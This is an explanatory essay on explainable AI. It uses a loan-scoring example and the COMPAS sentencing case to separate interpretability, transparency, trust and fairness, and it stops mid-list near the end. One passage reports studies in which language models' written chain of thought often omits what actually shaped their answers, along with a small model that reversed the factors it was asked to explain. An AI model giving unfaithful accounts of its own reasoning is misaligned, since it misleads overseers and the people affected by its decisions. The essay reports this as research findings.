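# What an explanation of an AI system should provide in different domains, and how interpretability, transparency, trust and fairness differ

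## What it means to explain a model, and who asks for it

An explanation of an AI system is information given to a person about why the system produced a certain output or how it behaves in general. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that looks for ways to provide such explanations. Most of the systems studied are machine-learning models. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output, and a computer sets the numbers inside it by fitting them to past examples.

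People wanted such information long before machine learning became common. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis, because its makers had written those rules by hand. A learned model has no hand-written rules to list, but some learned models are short enough to read. Engineers call the rest black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A model that is too complicated remains a black box even if its owner publishes it.

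### The lending example

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans. The model has four inputs: yearly income, existing debts, the number of payments the applicant missed in the past two years, and a band from 1 to 5 that the lender assigns to each postcode according to how often borrowers there have defaulted. In its simplest version the model adds and subtracts points:

score = 100 + 2 × income (in thousands of pounds) − debts (in hundreds of pounds) − 15 × missed payments − 5 × postcode band

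The lender approves anyone who scores 100 or more. Dana earns £30,000, owes £3,200, has missed one payment and lives in a band 3 postcode. Her score is 100 + 60 − 32 − 15 − 15 = 98, so the lender refuses her.

The lender could also feed the same four inputs to a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports that boosted-tree models lead the usual credit-scoring benchmarks, but nobody can read several hundred trees and say why Dana failed.

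### Why an accuracy figure was not enough

The lender might answer every question about Dana's refusal with one number, the share of past borrowers whose repayment the model predicted correctly. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people start to demand interpretability when a model's training objective, accurate prediction on test data, differs from what they want from the model in use. Lipton argues that if trust meant only confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose.

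In lending, a model's training objective differs from the lender's goals in several ways. The model is trained to predict past defaults, but the lender must also obey discrimination law, which is hard to write into a training objective. Applicants also react to the model. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't change their ability to repay.

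The accuracy figure can also mislead about how well a model will predict new cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same irrelevant patterns, so the accuracy figure could not reveal the problem. In the same way, the lender's accuracy figure could hide the model's reliance on a postcode where one factory closed in one bad year.

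### The main kinds of explanation

If a model is simple enough, the most direct explanation is the model itself. Dana can take the points formula, check the arithmetic and see how each input affected her score. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on about 10,000 home-equity credit applications with 23 inputs, released by the credit-scoring company FICO. Their model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency or length of credit history, estimates a risk from each group, and combines the ten estimates in a weighted sum. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Their model reached 0.806, and XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree program, reached 0.800. The difference is well within the variation between test splits.

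Rudin, a co-author of that work, calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns. Pratama and Tseng say that tree ensembles do have an advantage over simple regression, and that it is large enough that lenders are unwilling to give it up. Whether a readable model is less accurate probably depends on the data, so a lender should measure the difference rather than assume there is one. Lipton notes that even a linear model can be harder to understand than a compact neural network if it has enough inputs.

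Feature attribution divides one output among the inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. It starts from the average score of all applicants, reveals Dana's inputs one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected score. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders, 24 of them for four inputs. For a points formula with inputs that vary independently, all this shrinks to a short rule:

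contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose the average applicant earns £35,000, owes £2,500, has missed 0.4 payments and lives in band 2, which gives an average score of 129. Dana's income then contributes −10, her missed payment −9, her debts −7 and her postcode −5. Together they lower the score by 31, from 129 to 98. These contributions would change if Dana were compared only with approved applicants, even though she and the model would be the same.

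One counterfactual explanation of Dana's rejection is that with £200 less debt, she would have scored 100 and the lender would have approved her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the output would have changed if certain inputs had been different and the rest had stayed the same, ideally with as small a change as possible. A decision usually has several such explanations. Dana would also have got her loan with another £1,000 of income, a clean payment record or a postcode one band better. All four statements are true, but she can't undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues consider it an advantage that a counterfactual reveals nothing of the model's internal logic, since lenders guard their models. The disadvantage for Dana is that if she is told only about the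 £200 of debt, she never learns that her postcode counted against her.

Another kind of explanation shows similar past cases. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe a loan officer who checks a recommendation to approve an applicant by looking at similar applicants who were also approved. This method suits people who already think in cases. But they must still work out which similarities mattered, and the usefulness of the explanation depends on how the software measures similarity.

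If the lender uses boosted trees, an analyst can train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the first one's outputs, and then read the surrogate. Rudin objects that a surrogate which agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that both models use the same inputs. Rudin cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, a surrogate for the lender's model could use postcode where the original uses income.

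Finally, a lender might have a language model, a system that generates text, write out its reasoning before deciding on the loan. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, and they read like an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review tests in which researchers plant an answer in the prompt and check whether the written steps mention its influence. They did so about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and the review notes that such tests can overstate the problem. Work summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. A model hardly needs written steps to decide a loan from four inputs, so there is reason for extra caution about them here.

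In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models judge loan repayment and two other financial outcomes. They asked each model whether a given input would raise, lower or not change the prediction, and compared the answers with SHAP. On average, the answers matched for 25% to 57% of the inputs, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing would give 33%. These results are a reason to test today's strongest models, but not an estimate of how they would do, since those models are far more capable.

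The lender could instead keep its credit model and have a language model turn the attributions into prose. Pratama and Tseng built this with a small language model, and in a case they audited, the language model's text reversed the direction of three of the four factors the model was given. A larger model would probably reproduce the factors more accurately. But size alone does not solve the problem raised in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), that a language model explaining a credit model without seeing any attributions may pick factors that are plausible in credit generally but that the credit model never used.

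### Local or global, direct or post-hoc

These explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Dana's attribution, her counterfactual and her list of similar cases are local. The points formula is global, and so is a surrogate fitted to all applicants. Surrogates can also be local. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, generates variations on one application, records the model's output for each, gives more weight to those closer to the original, and fits a short linear formula to the results. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, so the formula may be accurate for people like Dana and wrong for everyone else.

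The other distinction is between reading a model directly and explaining it post-hoc, meaning afterwards and by a separate method. Someone who reads the points formula may misunderstand it, but the formula cannot misdescribe the model, because it is the model, whereas a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a credit agency that sends notices praising a customer for using little credit and warning the same customer about having too few accounts, which leaves it unclear whether the customer should borrow more or less. Some post-hoc explanations are still easy to check. Anyone with access to the model can test Dana's counterfactual by running the model again with £3,000 of debt.

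Post-hoc methods are attractive largely because, as Lipton acknowledges, they work on opaque models without reducing predictive performance. There is little alternative for language models, since nobody can read billions of numbers. Researchers have built tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three of these tools helped another AI system predict how a model's behaviour would change after an edit to its prompt. The system predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the transcript alone, although the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately planted quirks.

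### Who asks

Six parties may want an explanation of the lender's model, and they want different things from it.

| Party | In the lending example | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The data scientist who builds the model | Where the model goes wrong, and how to repair it |
| Deployer | The lender's management | Whether the model is lawful, sound and worth its cost |
| Professional user | The loan officer | Whether to follow this recommendation |
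| Affected person | Dana | Why the lender refused her, whether the reason is right, and what would change the result |
| Regulator or auditor | A financial supervisor | Whether the model treats applicants lawfully as a group |
| Accident investigator | A team that examines a serious failure | What the system did on that occasion, and why |

The first four match a grouping that *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) adopts from earlier research. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) adds the regulator, judge or auditor, who usually evaluates a system after the fact. The accident investigator also works after the fact but belongs in a separate category because the job is harder. An auditor can often run the lender's model on as many test applications as needed, while a car crash investigator has one event, whatever records survived it, and perhaps no way to recreate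 the conditions.

An explanation that serves one party can be useless to another.

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) describes a radiologist who wants the visual features behind an X-ray diagnosis, another physician who wants to know what the finding means, and a developer who wants the weights inside the model. In practice, explanations have mostly served developers. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that mainly engineers and data scientists used local explanations, to audit models before release, and that organisations seldom gave these explanations to the people affected by a decision.

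The parties' interests can also conflict. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that a deployer may want to hear that the system reduces costs, while an affected person may want to know whether it discriminates. The lender chooses which explanation Dana gets, and a short counterfactual that ends the correspondence will often suit the lender better than one that mentions her postcode.

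For these reasons, "the model must be explainable" is too vague a requirement for anyone to meet or fail. A usable requirement states which property the system or its explanation must have, for which party, and how to test for it. For the loan officer, the requirement might be a measured ability to spot wrong recommendations. For Dana, it might be a reason that the model actually used and that she can dispute. The usual names for such properties also cause confusion, because people speak of interpretable, transparent, trusted and fair systems as though having one of these properties meant having the others.

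## Telling interpretability, transparency, trust and fairness apart

These words are easiest to separate by what each one describes. Interpretability is the degree to which a particular person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. It depends on the reader as well as the model, so the same model can be interpretable to the data scientist but not to Dana. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, such as its workings, data, use or past record, whether or not anyone reads or understands that information.

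Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and a person can trust a bad system. Trust is warranted when it comes from the system's reliability for the task and would fall if that reliability fell. Fairness is a property of decisions or of the process behind them. A decision process is formally fair if it meets a stated statistical or causal criterion, for instance that a lender wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in every ethnic group. Perceived fairness is what people judge to be fair, which can differ from what is formally fair.

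Safety and accountability often appear on the same lists. Safety concerns the harm a system could do in use. Accountability belongs to the organisations around the system, and Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, define it as providing the evidence, such as data, permissions and logs, that lets someone determine who is responsible for an outcome and under which rules.

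| Term | What it describes | A question that tests it for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A model and a particular reader | Can Dana work out from the formula why she scored 98? |
| Transparency | Information that people can obtain | Can Dana get hold of the formula at all? |
| Trust | A person's attitude | Does the loan officer follow the score? |
| Fairness | A decision or the process behind it | Does the lender wrongly refuse good borrowers from one group more often than from another? |
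| Safety | A system in use | Could the system approve loans that ruin the people who take them? |
| Accountability | An organisation and its rules | If the refusal was wrong, who must answer for it? |

### Cases of one without the other

Suppose the lender switches to the boosted-tree model and publishes every tree. The model is about as transparent as a model can be, but Dana still can't follow it. If the lender instead returns to the points formula and keeps it secret, its own staff understand the model completely, but Dana can't see it.

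People can trust a system that is neither interpretable nor transparent. Loan officers may follow a credit score for years because a well-known company sells it, although nobody at the lender has inspected it. More information can also reduce trust. If the lender published figures showing that a third of the people it refused went on to repay similar loans elsewhere, fewer people would rely on its judgement, with good reason. Understanding a system can reduce trust too. An officer who understands the points formula knows that it ignores savings, and may overrule it for an applicant with £50,000 in the bank.

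A rule that everyone can read may still be unjust. "Refuse anyone who lives in band 5" is much simpler than the points formula, but it refuses careful borrowers because of what their neighbours did. Publishing the rule would make it transparent but no fairer. The points formula has a milder version of the same problem, since someone with exactly Dana's finances and a band 2 address scores 103 and gets the loan. Conversely, an auditor might find that a secret boosted-tree model refuses good borrowers at the same rate in every ethnic group. The model is fair by that criterion, although the public can't see it and its makers can't read it.

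Trust in a system doesn't always match how fair it is, partly because the people who trust it are often not the ones it treats badly. Customers who got their loans quickly may trust a lender that unfairly refuses other applicants. Applicants may also distrust a lender whose model is fair if that lender cheated their parents.

Safety and accountability are also distinct from interpretability and fairness. A lift can be safe even if none of its passengers could explain how the brake works. Accountability only means that somebody has to answer for a system's decisions, so a lender can have a named manager who signs off the model and a log of every decision, and still refuse people unfairly.

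### Lipton's five aims and three kinds of transparency

These distinctions matter partly because people who ask for interpretability want different things. Lipton reviewed the machine-learning literature in 2016 and found five aims for interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

Trust can mean confidence in a model's accuracy, comfort with a model one understands, or readiness to hand over control. Someone deciding whether to hand over control needs to know which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. For example, a lender loses no accuracy by letting a model decide on loans if it makes mistakes only where a loan officer would also make them, but should keep the officer if the model makes mistakes that any officer would catch.

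Lipton allows that reading a model can suggest causal hypotheses to researchers who hope to learn causes from it, but scientists then have to test those hypotheses by experiment. A model that links missed payments to default shows an association, and something else, such as illness, may cause both.

Transferability is the ability of a model to work under conditions that differ from those of its training data. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

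Informativeness matters to people who must combine a model's output with what they already know. Lipton compares them to a doctoral student who asks a supervisor where to submit a paper. The bare name of a conference may be the right answer, but the student can do little with it.

On fairness, Lipton notes that accuracy figures offer little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. Lipton also argues that for an affected person to contest a decision, the explanation would have to give reasons that could be shown to be false, and there would have to be some way to change the decision if they were. Lipton found little published work on this.

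A method that serves one of these aims may not serve another. For example, a list of similar past borrowers might inform the loan officer, but it can't establish what causes default, and it would not show whether the lender treats one ethnic group worse than another.

Lipton also divided transparency into three kinds. He used "transparency" to mean some understanding of how a model works, so publishing code that nobody could follow would not make a model transparent. All three kinds are therefore forms of interpretability under the definitions in the table above.

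*Simulatability* means that a person can take a model's inputs and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Dana can do this with the points formula in a minute. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation makes sense by itself. The formula is fairly decomposable, although Dana can't see the earlier calculation that produced the postcode band. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can mislead, because it depends on which other inputs the model uses. Lipton points out that a model may link vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age or weak immunity. The weight on debts could change considerably if the lender added an input for home ownership, because many people with large debts have mortgages and steady jobs.

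*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training provably reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

A linear model with ten thousand inputs has algorithmic transparency, but nobody could simulate it. A very large decision tree may be decomposable, since each branch is a plain statement about the applicant, but too big for anyone to understand as a whole. Human decision-making is not simulatable, decomposable or algorithmically transparent. People explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may be different from the one that produced the decision. Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they mean and show that the model meets it.

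### Target, role and justification

Zhang and colleagues searched the literature for things that people want from explainable AI, collected more than forty, and classified each along three axes.

The first axis is the target, which is whatever would have to change to meet the demand. It can be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the person or the institution. Fairness and safety mainly concern the AI system, trust concerns the person, and accountability concerns the institution. Faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, concerns the explanation method.

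The second axis is the functional role, or why somebody wants the property. Zhang and colleagues list five reasons: to know something, to act on it, to prevent harm, to shape a person's understanding or experience, and to justify a decision morally or legally. People can want the same property for different reasons and then disagree about whether they have it. A researcher may want a faithful explanation to learn how the credit model works, while the lender may want it so that customers will trust the lender. If customers trust the lender without reading the explanation, the lender will be satisfied even though the researcher has learned nothing.

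The third axis is the mode of justification, the kind of argument that supports the demand. Some demands, such as accuracy, rest on measurable facts. Others are means to an end, like a simple layout, or ethical commitments, like respect for a person's autonomy. Higher-order rules, such as legal compliance, govern how far the other demands reach. Fairness involves an ethical commitment and also needs a higher-order rule, because common statistical definitions of fairness can conflict and somebody has to choose between them. This axis is meant to stop people from treating ethical obligations and technical scores as interchangeable, as a lender would by excusing discrimination because its model has a slightly better AUC.

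The first of the three axes is the most useful for clearing up the confusion. People often use explanations to check whether a system is fair or safe, and then start to treat the explanation as the thing that needs to be fair or safe. Zhang and colleagues answer that explanations are "epistemic instruments", or tools for finding something out, and warn against trying to fix a biased system by changing the explanations it shows. Dana's attribution showed that her postcode lowered her score by five points compared with the average applicant. Rewriting that explanation would leave her score at 98, so the lender has to change the model to change the result.

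The classification is less firm than the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on their own reading of the literature and that nobody has tested it on a large scale. Many terms link to several categories on each axis, and some definitions are nearly empty, such as the one for transparency, "Have transparent systems". The axes are more useful as three questions to ask about a vague demand than as a settled classification of the field.

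### One score, four answers: COMPAS

COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending, is a good test of these distinctions because it fares differently on transparency, interpretability, fairness and trust. The company Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, which use it to plan supervision and treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to give three ratings from 1 to 10, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending.

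#### Transparency

The State of Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him as high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, partly on the ground that Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. He argued that nobody could check whether the score was accurate without knowing the weights.

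In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal, reasoning that Loomis could see the scores and check the report's list of 21 questions and answers about past arrests and similar matters. He therefore had some information about the data but none about how the scores were calculated.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat them as decisive when considering whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence that do not depend on the scores. Any report that includes the scores must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

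#### Interpretability

The judges did not understand the tool either. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers. The court had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject, which Abrahamson called a mistake.

Complexity was a problem as well as secrecy. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, report that COMPAS uses 137 variables from a questionnaire, so a typing error can easily go unnoticed. The complexity does not seem to have made COMPAS more accurate. Abrahamson cites a study in which a model with only four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues point to several other models that use age and counts of past crimes. These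 models match the accuracy of black-box machine learning, and a judge could memorise them.

Rudin and colleagues also found what looks like an error in Northpointe's documentation of the tool, which says that the score falls by the same amount for each additional year of age. They plotted the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that the defendants with these scores had nothing else counting against them, so the scores would show the effect of age alone. If the documentation were right, the lowest scores would form a straight line. Instead, they formed a curve that fell more steeply among the young. Only Northpointe could confirm the finding, since nobody else has the formula.

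#### Fairness

Journalists at ProPublica investigated the fairness of COMPAS without access to its formula. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool was biased against black people. One part of ProPublica's analysis needed only each person's score and race, and whether they reoffended. According to the Wisconsin court's summary, data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County showed that the tool was far more likely to overestimate risk for black defendants than for white defendants, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis and relied on a different definition of fairness.

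ProPublica also fitted a linear model to the scores, but this was weaker evidence because it assumed that the effect of age is linear. Rudin and colleagues estimated a curved effect of age and, after removing it, found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. This objection does not affect the difference in error rates. But they also found that a model that uses only age, which is about as readable as a model can be, is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. So the outputs were enough to detect a disparity, but not to identify its source.

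#### Trust

Wisconsin's courts kept using the COMPAS score. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an announcement by Northpointe's successor brand, equivant, described the ruling as allowing the state to continue using COMPAS to aid judges.

The evidence on whether the courts' trust was warranted is mixed. A New York study found the tool's accuracy satisfactory, at 71%. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A second California study, in 2010, found it reliable, although its scale for violence fell short of the usual standard. Wisconsin's judges were looking at the scores before the state had completed a study of how well they worked for its own population.

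Chief Justice Roggensack tried to limit the role of trust by saying that judges may "consider" the score but may not "rely" on it. It is doubtful that a judge can do the first without the second. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely.

### Why the words stay mixed up

One cause is that the field still has no agreed definitions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers separate interpretability from explainability (roughly, a system's capacity to provide explanations), while others use the words interchangeably. Zhong adds that the differences often come from the intuitions of particular disciplines rather than from a shared theory. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes the two words but states that it will use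 them loosely. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of the fifteen people interviewed about explaining language technology considered the words interchangeable. As a result, if the lender orders an "interpretable" model, one supplier may deliver the points formula and another a boosted-tree model with SHAP attributions, and both can claim to have met the order.

Standards bodies define the vocabulary differently. In the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, transparency is about what happened in the system, explainability is about how the system reached its decision, and interpretability is about why it did so and what the output means to the user. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way that people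 can understand. A note adds that explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?", which NIST assigns to interpretability. Dana's list of four contributions would count as explainability under the ISO/IEC definition. Under NIST's scheme, the list shows how the model reached 98, but she would still need to learn what 98 means for her application.

NIST and ISO/IEC are closer on transparency, which both treat as the availability of information. Other writers also require that the information be understandable. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes defining transparency as the accessibility and understandability of a system's inner workings to people without technical training. By that definition, a lender that published all its boosted trees would not be transparent, because laypeople could not understand them.

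Even if people agreed on definitions, they could still mistake explaining a system for making it fair. A company can add an explanation to a finished model, whereas a fairer model may require new data and new training, so it is tempting to improve only the explanation and call that progress. Lipton warned that people who optimise explanations to please their audience may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compared this to university admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" can disguise racial discrimination. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) calls the same danger fairwashing. An explanation has to leave things out for a person to understand it, and the omissions may include whatever makes the system unfair.

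Laws and policy documents also combine these aims. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people who use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This covers available information, understanding and sensible reliance. It is reasonable for a law to require all three, but problems arise when a supplier provides a thick manual and assumes that users will therefore understand the output and rely on it sensibly. According to Mattioli and colleagues, guidelines often call for explainable AI because their writers assume that it is central to making AI trustworthy, fair and justified.

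Such claims then spread from paper to paper. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), a survey, says that when a system can be explained it is transparent, "and therefore, the model is trusted". Its next sentence says that a system can be transparent but not interpretable, and soon afterwards the survey lists interpretability as a component of transparency. A later author can cite the survey as evidence that explanations produce trust, although the quoted sentence reports no measurement of trust. Similarly, many researchers had published papers on COMPAS before Rudin and colleagues noticed that its scores did not fit the documented effect of age.

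Questionnaires can add to the confusion by combining different concepts into one score. Suppose a lender asks its loan officers to rate how well they understand a system, how reliable it is and how fairly it treats applicants, then reports the average as "trust". If a new explanation screen makes the officers feel better informed, the average goes up, and the lender may conclude that they now think the system is fairer. Even studies that measure only trust may define it differently. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), which pools earlier studies, limits trust to confidence and predictability and excludes its emotional side.

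### Whether fairness and trust depend on understanding

The four properties are still related. There is a good argument that people need to understand a system before they can judge whether it is fair or deserves their trust. If Dana doesn't know that her postcode counted, she can't object to it. Loomis had the same difficulty with gender. He contended that COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor, and the State replied that the tool only compares each offender with others of the same gender. The two sides could not settle the point because the method was secret, and the court approved the use of gender either way.

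Rudin and colleagues conclude from cases like this that people can debate the fairness of a transparent model more easily than that of a secret one, whatever definition of fairness they prefer. They also conclude that transparency is itself a kind of procedural fairness. They consider it unfair to make life-changing decisions with an error-prone system if the people affected have no right to a clear explanation they can verify. They cite documented cases in which people received wrong COMPAS scores because of mistakes in their criminal records and had no way to correct them after the decision.

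But some judgements about fairness do not require understanding the model. ProPublica measured a difference in error rates without seeing the COMPAS formula. Someone with permission to run the lender's boosted-tree model could change only an applicant's postcode and see whether the decision changed, without being able to interpret the model. Understanding becomes much more important when people want to know where a disparity comes from, as in the argument over age and race in COMPAS.

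The remaining disagreement is about what fairness includes, which statistics can't settle because it depends on what people are owed. An auditor can measure fairness without examining how the system works if fairness concerns only how benefits and errors are distributed across groups. Rudin and colleagues believe it also includes a right to reasons, in which case a system that gives no reasons is unfair however well it does in the audit.

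Understanding is not sufficient either. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, point out that the path from inputs to output may be logically correct and still legally or ethically disputable. Dana may fully understand the points formula and still believe that nobody should lose a loan over a postcode. Longo and colleagues argue that she then needs a justification of the rule and a system of contestability, which lets her challenge the decision on its grounds and have it corrected. Mattioli and colleagues add that there are many questions of fairness that explanations cannot answer, such as who was left out of the data and who got to frame the problem.

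The argument about trust has similar limits. Mattioli and colleagues cite a proposal that explanations could lead to trustworthy AI if the user grasps the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what the user already considers acceptable. A post-hoc explanation may fail the first condition by misdescribing the model. The second condition depends on the soundness of the user's prior beliefs, so a loan officer who thinks that people from poor districts are unreliable will find the postcode band acceptable.

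People can also have good reasons to rely on things they don't understand. Mattioli and colleagues say that a tool for gaining knowledge needs no justification as long as its use is justified. Most people who use a thermometer couldn't explain how it works, but they are right to believe its readings because thermometers have a long record of being correct. A similar record could justify trust in the lender's model.

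A model's record covers only the conditions under which it was made. The pneumonia model predicted well as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatic patients aggressively. A doctor who could read the model and saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have had a reason to worry before anyone used it to ration care. Understanding a model is therefore most useful when its record is short or conditions are about to change. A lender whose model has worked through ten calm years has little evidence about how it will do in a recession, but a manager who can read the points formula can at least see that it does not include whether an applicant is about to lose their job.

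## Choosing the properties: whether domain or purpose decides

A lender must choose which properties its credit model's explanations should have before it can write a requirement for them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability, reports a survey in which 44.1% of practitioners did not know how to assess an explanation's quality. The paper argues that nobody can assess it until someone has stated the purpose and the properties required.

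The properties an explanation should have can be chosen by domain, such as finance, medicine or transport, or by purpose, such as debugging, deciding or auditing. If they depend on the domain, the lender needs one list for everyone who looks at its model. If they depend on the purpose, Dana, the loan officer and the financial supervisor need different lists, and the supervisor's should be much like that of an auditor in a hospital.

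### From aims to properties

Many published lists are hard to use because they treat goals such as fairness as properties of the explanation, a confusion that Zhang and colleagues describe. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that surveys have found no consensus on which properties matter, and that some lists include trustworthiness, acceptance and fairness. Lists for particular domains have the same problem. *A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* (Emamirad, Omran and colleagues, 2023) reports that trustworthiness, causality, informativeness, fairness, accessibility and privacy awareness are said to be critical in health and law. A hospital couldn't write a requirement from this list, because most of the items don't describe an explanation and the list treats health and law alike.

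*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) gives a much fuller list of 29 aims, collected from more than 100 papers. It matches them to five parties, the same ones as in the lending example except for the accident investigator. Deployers, for example, want people to accept the system. Most of the papers only asserted that explanations would help. For trust, the list includes 67 papers that did not test the claim and eleven that did. Of those eleven, two found an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Where a paper did not say who held an aim, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a party themselves, mostly by common sense.

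Langer and colleagues' model of how explanations work is more useful than the catalogue. In their model, a method produces information that changes what a person understands, and this understanding helps satisfy the person's aim. They also distinguish having a fair model from being able to tell whether it is fair, and explanations mainly help people tell. So the lender can turn a vague aim into a question about explanations by asking what Dana would have to understand to judge the model's fairness.

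### Maps drawn from the literature

*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) matches properties to three groups of users and seven purposes. The users are experts, non-experts such as loan applicants, and organisations that deploy AI. The purposes include debugging, removing bias and changing the output.

Hashemi and colleagues' reasoning is clearest for sparsity, which means that an explanation mentions few inputs. Someone who wants to change a decision needs a short explanation, but a developer may learn more from a long one. They imagine a counterfactual that lists ten changes that would move a heart patient from high to low risk. Eight of the changes concern the patient's job, so a developer who reads all ten can see that the model gives too much weight to work. Purpose also affects how realistic an explanation should be.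 An applicant needs advice that resembles real cases, whereas someone looking for bias against a small group has to examine unusual ones.

The table is less helpful for moral values, trustworthiness and legal requirements, where it lists the same six properties for every user, so nobody can use those rows to choose. One of the six is that the method should work on any type of model, which is convenient for an engineer but makes no difference to Dana. The table also lists the removal of bias only for experts. Dana can't remove a bias from the lender's model, but she has good reason to look for one.

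### Maps drawn from the law

In 2025, a group mainly from Prague, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, started from the EU's AI Act, which lists eight high-risk areas such as education, employment and access to essential services. They sorted the uses of AI in these areas by four kinds of impact on people. Separately, they linked four roles (provider, deployer, auditor and subject) to four purposes. Impacts and purposes both lead to a set of six properties:

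- *Faithfulness*: the explanation reflects what the model did.
- *Robustness*: small changes to the input do not upset the explanation.
- *Intuitiveness*: a layperson can understand it.
- *Verifiability*: an expert can compare it with existing knowledge.
- *Actionability*: it suggests what to change.
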